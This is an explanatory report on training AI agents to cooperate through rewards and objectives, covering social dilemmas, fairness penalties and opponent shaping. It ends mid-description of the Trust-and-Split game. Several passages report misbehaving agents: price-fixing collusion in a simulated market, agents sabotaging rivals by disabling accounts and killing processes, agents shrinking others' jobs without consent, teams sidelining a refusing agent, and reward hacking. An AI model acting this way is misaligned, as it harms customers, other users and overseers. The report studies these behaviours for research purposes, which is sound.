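# Training AI agents to cooperate through data, objectives and rewards

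## What cooperation demands of an AI agent and where training can act

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions over several steps to reach a goal, such as a program that books travel or one that writes and tests software. These agents now have to share things like calendars, budgets and roads with other people's agents and with people who never asked for their services. Cooperation means accepting a loss, or giving up a gain, so that a group or another party does better. Developers can try to train an agent to cooperate by choosing the data it learns from, the objective it pursues and the behaviour they reward. Proposals range from fairness bonuses in simulated games to the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's idea that AI should care for people as a mother cares for her child.

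### Two games

Game theorists study cooperation with small games, and two of them carry most of the argument. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or to defect, that is, to take the individually profitable action at the other's expense. A's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
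| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A earns more by defecting whatever B does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. B faces the same payoffs, so if each player maximizes its own payoff, both defect and get 1, although both would have gotten 3 by cooperating.

The public goods game has the same trap with more people in it. Four players start with 10 units each and put as much as they like into a common pot. The pot doubles, and the four split it evenly regardless of who paid in. A player who contributes c, when the four contributions add up to C, ends with

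10 − c + (2 × C) / 4.

Each unit a player puts in the pot is doubled and split equally among the four players, so the contributor gets half a unit back. Contributing a unit therefore leaves that player half a unit worse off, whatever the others do, and gives the other three 1.5 units in total. If all four give everything, each ends with 20, compared with the 10 each keeps if nobody gives. A player who gives nothing while the other three give everything ends with 25 and leaves them with 15 each, so every player is tempted to hold back.

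Both games are social dilemmas, in which each party gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. Real situations often have this structure, although nobody specifies the payoffs. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes so that its user can decide later. This helps the user, but it stops helping once everyone's assistant does it. The paper also reports results from GovSim, a 2024 set of simulations in which language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases.

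### How the field took shape

In chess one side's gain is the other's loss, so the players have nothing to cooperate about. The two games above mix common and conflicting interests. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) argued that such mixed cases deserved far more attention than they were getting. Two players with two options each can face 144 distinct games, counting only how each player ranks the outcomes, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. But machine learning's famous successes had come in contests such as backgammon, chess, Go, poker and StarCraft. By a rough keyword count, 10–15% of the citations to multi-agent work in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers.

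As a remedy, Dafoe and colleagues proposed a research field, cooperative AI, that would help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. They wrote for the first workshop under that name, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2020. A month earlier, Bertino, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2020) had asked for a US federal research programme on much the same subject in *Artificial Intelligence & Cooperation*. In May 2021, a commentary in *Nature* announced the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that began with a $15 million commitment from a Swiss nonprofit, the Center on Emerging Risk Research.

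Much of the early agenda concerned skills: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and building institutions. Dafoe and colleagues took the agents' fundamental goals as given. Training an agent to be cooperative goes further because it changes what the agent is disposed to do.

### Reasons to cooperate

An agent may cooperate purely out of self-interest. Suppose the two players in the prisoner's dilemma meet again after each round with probability p, and each stops cooperating for good once the other has defected. Steady cooperation then earns each player an average total of 3 / (1 − p). Defecting from the start earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an average total of 5 + p / (1 − p). Cooperating earns at least as much whenever p is at least one half. Such cooperation lasts only while another round is likely enough and each player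 can see what the other did. Repeated play doesn't always lead agents to cooperate, though. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could talk to each other, but they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time.

An agent may also cooperate because its reward includes what happens to others, with each unit that another player gains counting as w units of its own. Against a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is then worth 3 + 3w and defecting 5, so the agent cooperates when w exceeds two thirds. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting 1 + w, so w only needs to exceed one quarter. In the public goods game, a contributed unit returns 0.5 to its owner and 1.5 to the others, so the agent contributes when w exceeds one third. Such an agent cooperates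 even in a single round that nobody observes, but a defector can exploit it, getting 5 while the agent's user gets 0.

An agent may also cooperate because of a norm, a shared expectation about conduct that members of a group follow and may enforce. It can put 10 units in the pot because that is what players in this group do. An agent following a norm doesn't have to calculate the payoffs, but it has to know which norm is in force. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on different driving conventions. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. One copy learned to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for unspecialised copies.

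In a single round, all of these agents behave the same way, each contributing its 10 units. They behave differently when conditions change, such as when the last round is announced, a stranger joins the game or the group has different customs. This is a question of generalisation, meaning whether behaviour learned in training carries over to different situations. An agent that has learned only that contributing earns reward in one game may have learned very little about anyone's welfare.

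### Cooperation with whom

An agent can cooperate with its user, with other agents, or with people outside the exchange, and cooperating with one group may harm another. Dafoe and colleagues call the relation between an agent and its user "vertical", because the user's wishes have priority, and use "horizontal" for relations among several parties whose preferences all count. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) similarly distinguishes direct alignment with a user from social alignment with wider stakeholders. Its example is an agent that faithfully runs an online business for its owner and, in doing so, charges customers unfairly or buys products that seriously damage the environment.

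Agents can also cooperate with one another in ways that harm others. Anthropic placed between three and eight agents in a simulated market, each with the same wholesale costs and told to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, the agents had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they used the public listings to match each other's prices to the penny. In prisoner's dilemma terms, the sellers get 3 each instead of 1, at their customers' expense. Agents have also coordinated to cause harm outside simulations. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* recounts how OpenAI agents worked together to attack the company Hugging Face in July 2026. A developer therefore has to decide whose welfare counts before training for "more cooperation".

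### Why a loyal agent for everyone is not enough

AI alignment has traditionally meant getting one agent to reliably pursue what one person wants. If two people send perfectly aligned agents into one round of the prisoner's dilemma, each agent defects, because that serves its user best whatever the other does. Each user receives 1, even though neither agent has malfunctioned. Hammond and colleagues conclude more generally that aligning agents with different actors cannot prevent conflict where the actors' interests diverge. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) distinguishes intra-agent alignment from collective alignment and argues that developers have to establish alignment again at the level of the group.

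The payoff table proves the point for users whose interests conflict as sharply as those in the table. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measured what happens in more ordinary conditions. In one of its four simulated environments, between 4 and 16 researchers each ask an agent to run a queue of jobs overnight, and all the jobs share a budget of tokens (the units of text that language models process) that is too small for everyone. A single agent coordinating for all the researchers achieved 64% of the best possible value with Claude Opus 5 and 32% with Claude Sonnet 5. Separate agents for each researcher achieved 30% and 12% when they could message one another, and 7% and 2% when they could not.

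Greed explains little of this. As teams of Sonnet 5 agents grew from four to sixteen, the share of agents that ever took any action fell from 66% to 10%. Opus 5 agents never shut down or shrank another user's job without consent. GPT and Qwen agents did so several times per run, and the runs in which this happened usually scored higher. The problem seems to have been that no agent took responsibility for ranking the jobs across users. The coordinator could also see every request, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of loyalty to one user from the effect of not knowing what the other users had requested.

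Simple instructions recovered some of the loss. In the token-budget environment, Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent and told it to rank jobs by value, and the Claude teams with four or eight users then outperformed the coordinator. In a simulated clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the coordinator's 84.3%. Training is therefore not the only remedy, and it may not be the easiest one where someone runs the whole system. In open settings, nobody can appoint a lead or set rules for all the agents. For those settings, Paliskara and colleagues call for research on training agents to consider the welfare of other agents and their users.

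Agents behave worse when their instructions are directly incompatible. Anthropic had three copies of the same model rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling any of them about the others. With every model tested, the agents soon began to sabotage one another, disabling accounts and writing scripts that killed rival processes. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, whereas most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. This is progress between generations of models, though agents from the Mythos family often locked the others out before making peace.

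Agents that share a goal can still behave less ethically as a team than a single agent would. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 business tasks that set profit against ethics. The teams did better on the business goals but adhered less closely to the published principles that Anthropic trains its models to follow. With Claude Opus 4.1, the single agent scored 2.92 points higher than the team on a seven-point ethics scale, and 2.27 points higher when Shen and colleagues excluded cases in which an agent refused the task. Part of the explanation is that when one agent in a team refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and finished the proposal without it. Shen and colleagues claim only that there are realistic scenarios in which teams are more effective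 but less aligned, and Opus 4.1 is an old model, but teams of newer models might also work around an agent that refuses.

### How a language model becomes an agent, and where a designer can act

Most of these agents are language models connected to tools, and developers build them in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the developer trains a neural network to predict text across an enormous collection of writing. The model picks up language, facts and a great many descriptions of people sharing, cheating and punishing cheats. Midtraining is a shorter stage at the end of pretraining that uses selected text. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, using example answers, people's or other models' preferences between answers, and rewards. Finally, the developer connects the model to tools such as a browser or a code editor and lets it work in a loop, in which it reads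 the situation, chooses an action and observes the result.

Rewards in post-training act through reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that earned more. A reward function turns what happened into a number, and the agent's policy is its learned rule for choosing an action in each situation. If the reward is the agent's own payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, and the opponent's choices do not depend on the agent's, the policy shifts towards defection, because defection earns more against either choice. In an interview for *Training Artificial Intelligence to Compromise* (Conn, 2016), the computer scientist David Parkes described the design problem as how to construct rewards for individual AIs so that the combined system behaves well.

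A designer can act on the records, the objective or the reward. Records can be added in pretraining, in midtraining and in the example answers of post-training, and might include histories of groups that kept their pot full or stories about AI systems that contributed their share. The objective settles whose gains count. In the public goods game, an agent meant to maximise its own user's holdings keeps the 10 units, while an agent meant to maximise the total for all four players contributes them, because each unit contributed raises the total by one unit. The reward is the number that training computes from the agent's conduct. A designer can leave it at the agent's own payoff or add an intrinsic reward, a term on top of the payoff from the game, such as the weight w above. The reward may not match the objective, for example when a designer wants a thriving group but can measure only contributions.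 An agent that finds a way to score contributions without helping anyone is reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend.

All of this assumes that someone wants to train a cooperative agent. *Cooperative Agents*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's online course, predicts that most people and companies would choose an assistant that puts them first over one that always puts the common good first. A user who receives 0 because their agent met a defector would probably make the same choice. Hammond and colleagues add that changing agents' objectives is unlikely to help when self-interested companies develop those agents independently, since no company controls what the others train. An agent that people will deploy therefore has to cooperate without being easy to exploit, unless the law binds every developer to the same restraint.

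## Fairness as part of the reward in multi-agent games

Inequity aversion is an intrinsic reward that penalizes an agent for the gap between its own payoff and everyone else's, rather than giving weight w to another player's gains. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed it in 1999 as a model of how people behave in laboratory games. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) turned it into a reward for reinforcement learning in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, and researchers still use their agent as a baseline.

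The agent receives

own payoff − α × (average shortfall) − β × (average advantage).

The shortfall is how far the agent is behind each other player, counting zero for players it is level with or ahead of. The advantage is how far it is ahead of each other player, counting zero for players it is level with or behind. Suppose an agent has 4 units and the other three players have 10, 4 and 1. Its average shortfall is (6 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 2 and its average advantage is (0 + 0 + 3) / 3 = 1, so it receives 4 − 2α − β. Hughes and colleagues loosely compare the shortfall penalty to envy and the advantage penalty to guilt.

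### What the penalties do to the prisoner's dilemma

With these penalties, the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section becomes:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | −5α, 5 − 5β |
| A defects | 5 − 5β, −5α | 1, 1 |

The payoffs don't change when both players get the same amount. Against a cooperator, A gets 3 for cooperating and 5 − 5β for defecting, so cooperating is at least as good once β reaches 0.4. Against a defector, A gets 1 for defecting and −5α for cooperating, so defecting remains best however large the penalties are. With β above 0.4, each player does best by matching the other, so the dilemma becomes a coordination problem in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable.

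Which outcome the players reach depends on what they expect of each other. If β is 0.6 and α is zero, A does better by cooperating when it thinks B is more than 50% likely to cooperate. Cooperating first is riskier if α is 0.5, because the shortfall penalty lowers A's reward further when A cooperates and B defects. A then does better by cooperating only if it thinks B is more than 78% likely to cooperate.

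### Comparing payoffs over time

In longer games, payoffs arrive at different moments. An agent that has just eaten an apple is not meaningfully richer than one that ate an apple a step earlier. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals that fade:

new total = γλ × old total + reward just received.

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, and λ, a setting between 0 and 1, controls the fading. If γλ were 0.95, an apple worth 1 would add 1 to the total at first, then 0.95, then about 0.90, for a sum of 20 over all steps. An agent ahead of everyone else loses β times its advantage at every step, so a β of 0.05 would cancel the apple's value. This helps explain why such small values of β can work. In their search over settings, Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with an α of 5 and a β of 0.05, which is far below the 0.4 needed in the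 single-round game.

The penalties also arrive early. An agent that eats too much now may go hungry hundreds of steps later, and learning algorithms are bad at connecting an action with such a distant consequence. But the advantage penalty starts as soon as the agent pulls ahead. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared.

### Cleanup and Harvest

They tested the idea in two video-game-like worlds, each with five agents that see only a small window around themselves. Eating an apple earns a reward of 1. In one, Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard, but waste keeps building up in a separate body of water and slows their growth. No apples grow once the waste covers 40% of the water, and every episode starts beyond that point, so some agents have to clean before any can eat. Cleaning earns nothing and takes an agent away from the orchard, so each agent would rather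 eat while others clean.

Harvest requires restraint instead of work. An apple has a 5% chance of regrowing each step if at least three other apples are nearby, 2% with two and 0.5% with one. With none nearby it never regrows, so a group that strips an area loses its apples for the rest of the episode. In both games an agent can give up 1 reward to fire a beam that reduces another agent's reward by 50.

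Agents trained only on their own payoffs did badly in both games. In Cleanup, the advantage penalty solved the problem. In groups where all five agents had it, two consistently cleaned large amounts of waste. The shortfall penalty did not help there. In Harvest, the advantage penalty helped only slightly, while the shortfall penalty worked well even when just one agent in five had it. That agent fined the others when they took too much, and the group learned to leave apples growing.

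Hughes and colleagues attribute the difference to what agents learn from each penalty. An agent that is ahead in Cleanup can close the gap by cleaning, because cleaning grows apples for the others. Leaving an apple uneaten in Harvest does not reliably close the gap, but a fine punishes an overeater at the right time and place. The fines were very wasteful, though. With each hit, the two agents together lose 51 apples' worth of reward, and fines used up much of what the Harvest groups gained.

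### Choosing a share with an angle

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how a person prefers to divide resources between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, expressed it as an angle:

angle = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward).

The angle is 0° when the agent has everything, 45° when it has as much as the others have on average, and 90° when the others have everything. The designer gives each agent a target angle. The agent then receives its own payoff minus k times the distance between the actual and target angles, where k is a weight.

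A simpler version sets the agent's reward to cos φ times its own payoff plus sin φ times the others' average payoff. Tan φ then acts as the weight w from the previous section, so the threshold of two thirds for cooperating with a cooperator corresponds to an angle of about 34°. The target version behaves more like inequity aversion. A target of 45° penalises neither of the equal outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma, (3, 3) and (1, 1), so both are stable if k is large enough.

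McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents on Cleanup and on a variant of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches. They drew five agents at random for each episode. In uniform populations every agent had the same target, and in mixed ones the targets varied around an average. The table gives the group's total return and an equality score, where 1 means every agent earned the same.

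| Population | Harvest return | Harvest equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform, 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The uniform altruists produced a lot but shared it very unequally. Each tried to leave all the apples to the others, which they could not all do at once. Most ended up doing the selfless work, and a few specialised in eating. Giving agents different targets resolves this conflict because some are then more willing than others to collect apples. In the mixed population that McKee and colleagues examined in each game, agents with higher targets cleaned more waste in Cleanup and more often spared the last apple of a patch in Harvest.

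McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity helps, but their comparison is weaker than it looks. They trained no uniform population at 75°, so the excellent Cleanup result may be due as much to the angle as to the mixture. At 45°, where they trained both kinds, mixing made little difference. A wider spread of targets was associated with slightly higher median returns in Harvest when the average target was high, but the corresponding effect in Cleanup was not statistically significant.

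### Shared rewards and the lazy agent

A designer could also avoid the comparison by giving every agent the group's average reward. This removes the incentive to defect, since an agent can no longer gain at the group's expense. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) objects that a shared objective removes the conflict between individual and group interests that makes cooperation a problem, leaving only a coordination problem. Sharing the reward also creates what researchers call the lazy agent problem.

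An agent with a shared reward is rewarded for work it did not do. Suppose one of two agents has learned to clean well. The other now gets a decent reward whatever it does, and if it leaves the orchard to practise cleaning, the group eats fewer apples while it learns, so it may never learn to clean. This problem is worse in large groups. With a hundred agents, one extra apple changes each agent's reward by a hundredth of the apple's value, and random variation in the other 99 agents' results easily hides such a small change.

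Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, observed this in a harder Cleanup with two agents, where the cleaning tool fails half the time. With a shared reward, one agent cleaned and the other only ate in all ten training runs. With inequity aversion, both cleaned in two runs out of ten. Wei and colleagues then combined concern for the other agent with concern for equality in one formula:

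(a × own^ρ + (1 − a) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The number a sets how selfish the agent is. When ρ is 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted average, and lower values of ρ favour equal outcomes. For example, if a and ρ are both 0.5, an even split of 2 and 2 is worth 2, while 4 and 0 is worth 1. The formula uses each agent's future rewards, whereas Hughes and colleagues compared past rewards.

With this reward, both agents cleaned in nine runs out of ten, and the shared-reward pairs earned 42% less than these pairs did. In the hard version of the game, sharing the cleaning worked better than leaving it all to one agent. But division of labour is not bad in itself, and in the ordinary version the new reward got both agents cleaning in only six runs.

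### What newer experiments have changed

The most thorough recent test confirms that inequity aversion can work in Cleanup and casts doubt on it in Harvest. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained groups of five in Cleanup with several kinds of reward and repeated each on eight fresh random seeds:

| Reward in Cleanup | Group's return | Poorest agent's return |
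| --- | --- | --- |
| Own payoff only | 248 | 5 |
| Inequity aversion, as in Hughes and colleagues | 964 | 96 |
| Bonus for the others' average reward | 1,530 | 0 |
| Inequity aversion with estimates and a look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 |

Agents given a bonus for others' rewards produced the most apples, so this method would have ranked first on total output alone, but the apples were also divided least fairly. The two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing.

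The look-ahead method in the last row of the table corrects a fault in the original method. An agent that has just eaten looks far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though apples will soon grow for the cleaner. When Mohamed and colleagues set a strong advantage penalty on true rewards, the agents stopped eating. The look-ahead adds an estimate of what each agent is about to earn to that agent's running total. Each of the five agents then took about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. But the look-ahead depends on seeing the whole map. When agents saw only a window around themselves, the estimates were wrong about who was ahead, and cooperation collapsed.

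In Mohamed and colleagues' seven-agent version of Harvest, agents trained with inequity aversion on true rewards ended with an average return of −1,935, compared with 211 for agents trained only on their own payoffs. Only fines can push the total below zero, and reaching −1,935 takes about 38 hits per episode even if nobody eats any apples. The uncertainty is very large (±4,576), which suggests that agents fined each other heavily in a few runs but not in the others. The result does not refute the earlier finding that a single penalised agent could protect the apples, because Mohamed and colleagues used more agents, another learning algorithm and a view of the whole map. It does show that combining a shortfall penalty with the ability to fine others can lead to very low returns.

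In Cleanup, the same agents' return also depended on group size, falling from 820 with three agents to 345 with seven. In Harvest, Mohamed and colleagues ran a control that rescaled each agent's own reward and ignored the other agents' rewards. The control earned 302, more than the ordinary selfish agents, and its poorest agent earned more than the poorest agent under any other method. Some of the improvement that researchers credit to social preferences may therefore come from rescaling the reward.

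All of these experiments use small networks trained from scratch on one game, so they are better evidence about what a reward does than about how a modern language model would behave.

### Can others exploit a fair-minded agent?

Inequity aversion gives some protection against defectors in the prisoner's dilemma. An agent that puts a fixed weight above two thirds on another player's gains cooperates even with a known defector, while an inequity-averse agent defects. The protection is weaker when the agent has to act before it knows what the others will do, or when helping one player means helping all of them.

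The four-player public goods game shows the second difficulty. If the other three players give everything, the agent does best by contributing once β exceeds 0.5. If one of the three gives nothing, β has to exceed 0.75 + α/2, because contributing now puts the agent behind the free rider. With two free riders the threshold is 1.5 + 2α, which is unreasonably high because an agent with β above 1 would destroy a unit of its own reward to avoid being a unit ahead of everyone else. An agent with a moderate β will therefore stop contributing when enough others hold back, while one with a very high β will keep contributing even as others free ride.

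Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that agents with the advantage penalty are "quite exploitable", and their Cleanup groups needed most or all members to have the penalty. This is a serious weakness for an agent that has to deal with other companies' agents. The shortfall penalty offers some defence because it gives an agent a reason to fine free riders, but the fines may do more harm than the free riding. The agents that Wei and colleagues trained rarely punished anyone.

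A better defence would be to cooperate only with those who cooperate in return. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, varied how much agents cared about one another during training and left them uncertain about how much they did, and reciprocity and teams emerged. The agents had to learn from experience who was worth helping, which is closer to a deployed agent's situation than training with identical partners is. Other researchers let agents reward or punish one another directly.

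### Whose payoffs count?

Every formula in this section requires a list of players and a measure of how well each is doing. The designer of a simulation has both. Hughes and colleagues let each agent see every player's running total of rewards at every step. Outside a simulation, an agent cannot look up how rewarding an outcome was for someone else.

Mohamed and colleagues tried to do without this information. Each of their agents learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then applies the same prediction to another agent's observed behavior to estimate what it would have earned in that agent's place. With these estimates, agents cooperated in all three games tested, and the best inequity-averse result in the Cleanup table used them. But the method assumes that all agents want the same things. When two of the five Cleanup agents valued apples at 2 instead of 1, those two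 ate about as many apples as everyone else and ended with about twice the return. Agents that saw the true rewards did not correct for the difference either.

Unequal payoffs cause worse problems when agents are rewarded for equality. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) put ten agents in Harvest, where half earned a reward of 0.5 per apple and half earned 1.5. Under inequity aversion, the low earners fell behind, received heavy penalties and stopped moving. Under social value orientation with a target of equality, they seem to have singled out and zapped the high earners, which in this version removes an agent from the game for 25 steps. The reward encouraged this because zapping a higher earner narrows the gap.

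A prisoner's dilemma from the same paper shows how comparing raw outcomes can penalize the victim instead of the exploiter. The second prisoner has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If the first cooperates and the second defects, the first gets three years and the second gets five. An advantage penalty would then fall on the first prisoner, who cooperated and was betrayed. Demir and colleagues instead measure each player against its own range, from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best. The cooperator then scores 0 and the defector 1, so the defector is the one with the advantage. In their games, agents trained with this adjustment, and with stronger social penalties for more powerful agents where abilities differed, cooperated sooner and stopped attacking high earners.

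The adjustment is also a moral choice. In the games, each agent's range runs from its lowest to its highest running total so far, so an agent that has never had much needs very little to count as doing well. The designer also decides by hand which agents have more power and how much more to require of them. A designer could also compare agents on something other than earnings. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, a 2025 study of Cleanup, uses an intrinsic reward that mainly penalises an agent for having a lower reputation than its peers.

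These measures protect only the agents whose rewards they count. The sellers in Anthropic's simulated market, who matched each other's prices to the penny, could have earned identical profits and incurred no inequity penalty. The penalty would have discouraged any seller from undercutting the rest, because the extra sales would have raised its profits above theirs. To discourage the price-fixing, the designer would have had to include the customers' losses in the reward as well.

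## Rewards, penalties and reputations given by other agents

An inequity-averse agent cooperates because its designer added a penalty for unequal payoffs to its reward. Agents can also put pressure on one another by rewarding help, penalizing free riders or refusing to help anyone with a bad record. Each agent can then keep pursuing its own payoff, which suits settings where many companies train agents and none controls the rewards of the others' agents. But agents have to learn to apply this pressure well, and an agent that can influence others may also be able to exploit them.

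### Agents that learn to pay one another

Adding "give a reward" to agents' list of actions and training them as usual rarely works well. The giver loses reward immediately, but the recipient changes its behaviour only after many updates, usually several episodes later. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action only with what follows in the same episode, so the giver learns not to give rewards.

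Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, dealt with this by giving each agent two separately trained parts. One is an ordinary policy. The other is an incentive function, a neural network that takes in what the agent sees and what the others have just done, and sets a reward for each of them between zero and a fixed maximum. Training repeats four steps:

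1. The agents play an episode and pay one another according to their incentive functions.
2. Each agent updates its policy by reinforcement learning, counting the payments it received as part of its reward.
3. The agents play another episode with their updated policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to raise its own game payoff in the second episode, minus a charge for what it paid in the first.

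The last step relies on the chain rule from calculus. For a payer A and a recipient B,

effect of the payment on A's payoff = (effect of the payment on B's policy) × (effect of B's policy on A's payoff).

A can calculate the first factor using B's learning rule, which shifts B towards the actions that earned it more reward. If rewarding B for cleaning makes B clean more, and B's cleaning makes apples grow for A, A learns to reward B for cleaning.

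The main test was a game called Escape Room. An agent gets 10 for leaving through a door, but the door opens only while enough other agents hold a lever, and an agent loses 1 for moving to the lever. The best possible total is 9 with two agents and 8 with three, two of whom must hold the lever. Agents trained only on their own payoffs ended with negative totals because none would hold the lever. Agents with an added "give a reward" action sometimes escaped, but their results varied widely between runs. The agents with incentive functions came close to the best possible totals, even when they had to infer the others' policies from behaviour, though they then learned more slowly.

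Yang and colleagues also trained pairs of agents on small versions of Cleanup, a game in which someone has to clear waste before apples grow. One agent became the cleaner, and the other ate almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. The pair collected more apples than inequity-averse agents did, and nearly as many as a pair trained by a central algorithm on their joint reward. In tests with scripted partners, the apple-eating agent at first gave much larger rewards for clearing waste than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. Late in training it rewarded misses too, probably because its real partner no longer missed and it had forgotten the difference.

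### How a payer can exploit the agent it pays

When both agents could reward each other, they reached mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. When Yang and colleagues then paired an agent that could give rewards with an ordinary learner that could only receive them, the learner cooperated and the rewarding agent defected.

The payoff table from the first section shows why. If A defects, B gets 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating, so A can make cooperating the better choice for B by paying it anything above 1 to cooperate. With a payment of 1.1, A ends with 5 − 1.1 = 3.9 and B with 1.1, barely more than B gets under mutual defection. Together they receive 5, less than the 6 they would receive if both cooperated. B accepts this deal because its learning responds only to its own reward, and A has no reason to offer more.

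The agents in these experiments cannot refuse a reward from another agent, and Yang and colleagues leave open how to stop an agent from misusing its incentive function. The method lets one agent add directly to another agent's training reward, and companies are unlikely to let a stranger's agent do that. Outside a simulation, agents would have to offer something the recipient's owner already values, such as money or computing time.

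### Shaping how another agent learns

An agent can influence another's learning without giving it rewards. Researchers call this opponent shaping, and *LOQA* (2024) describes it as steering the other agent throughout its learning process. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea with a method known as LOLA.

An ordinary learner treats the other agent as a fixed part of its surroundings. A LOLA agent assumes that the other agent is about to learn something, and maximises

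V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂).

Here V₁ is the agent's own expected total payoff, θ₁ and θ₂ are the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and Δθ₂ is the change that the other agent's next learning step will make. This adds a term to the ordinary update:

(effect of θ₂ on V₁) × (effect of θ₁ on the direction in which the other agent learns).

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, this term favours reciprocity. If A always cooperates or always defects, B earns more by defecting and learns to defect. If A cooperates only after B has cooperated, B earns more by cooperating and learns to cooperate, which raises A's payoff. A therefore moves towards tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.

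Foerster and colleagues used payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection, with 0 for a lone defector and −3 for its victim. Over 50 training runs, LOLA agents with exact calculations played in line with tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for ordinary learners. The average payoffs show that each agent also gains by switching to LOLA, whichever method the other uses:

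| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary and ordinary | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and ordinary | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |

An agent that anticipated a LOLA agent's learning step gained nothing from doing so, scoring −1.17 against it. Foerster and colleagues did not test opponents that search more widely for ways to exploit LOLA.

LOLA has serious limits. It works best with access to the other agent's internal settings. In a game where two agents collect red and blue coins, and taking the other's colour hurts the other agent, LOLA agents with this access picked their own colour about 80% of the time. When they had to estimate the settings from behaviour, they did so about 60% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from indiscriminate picking. LOLA also assumes that the other agent is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents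 meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent acts as if it can shape the other without having to adapt in return. The amount of computation also grows with the square of the number of settings in the agent's network, which rules LOLA out for language models.

### Advantage alignment and language models

A newer method, advantage alignment, gets a similar effect much more cheaply. It uses a quantity that many reinforcement learning algorithms already compute, the advantage of an action, meaning how much better things turned out than the agent could have expected. Ordinary training makes an action more likely if the agent's own advantage, A₁, is positive. Advantage alignment replaces A₁ with

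A₁ now + β × (sum of A₁ over earlier rounds) × A₂ now,

where A₂ is the other agent's advantage, β sets the strength of the extra term, and recent rounds count for more in the sum.

Suppose that cooperating has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +2 for its partner, and that β is 1. If recent rounds have gone well and the sum is +1, the total is −1 + 2 = +1, and the agent learns to cooperate. If they have gone badly and the sum is −1, the total is −1 − 2 = −3, and the agent learns not to cooperate. The extra term therefore rewards the agent for helping its partner when the agent has been doing well, and for hurting its partner when the agent has been doing badly.

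Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, applied this to Qwen 2.5, a 7-billion-parameter language model. They first trained models from several families to maximize their own payoffs in three repeated games. All became greedy, including those that had cooperated fairly often before training.

In their most demanding game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide 10 coins. Each privately draws rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. They exchange one message each and then propose how many coins to take. If both ask for everything, they split the coins evenly and average 27.5 each. If they tell the truth and give all the coins to the player who values them more, they average 50 each over many rounds, since both are equally likely to have the winning hand.

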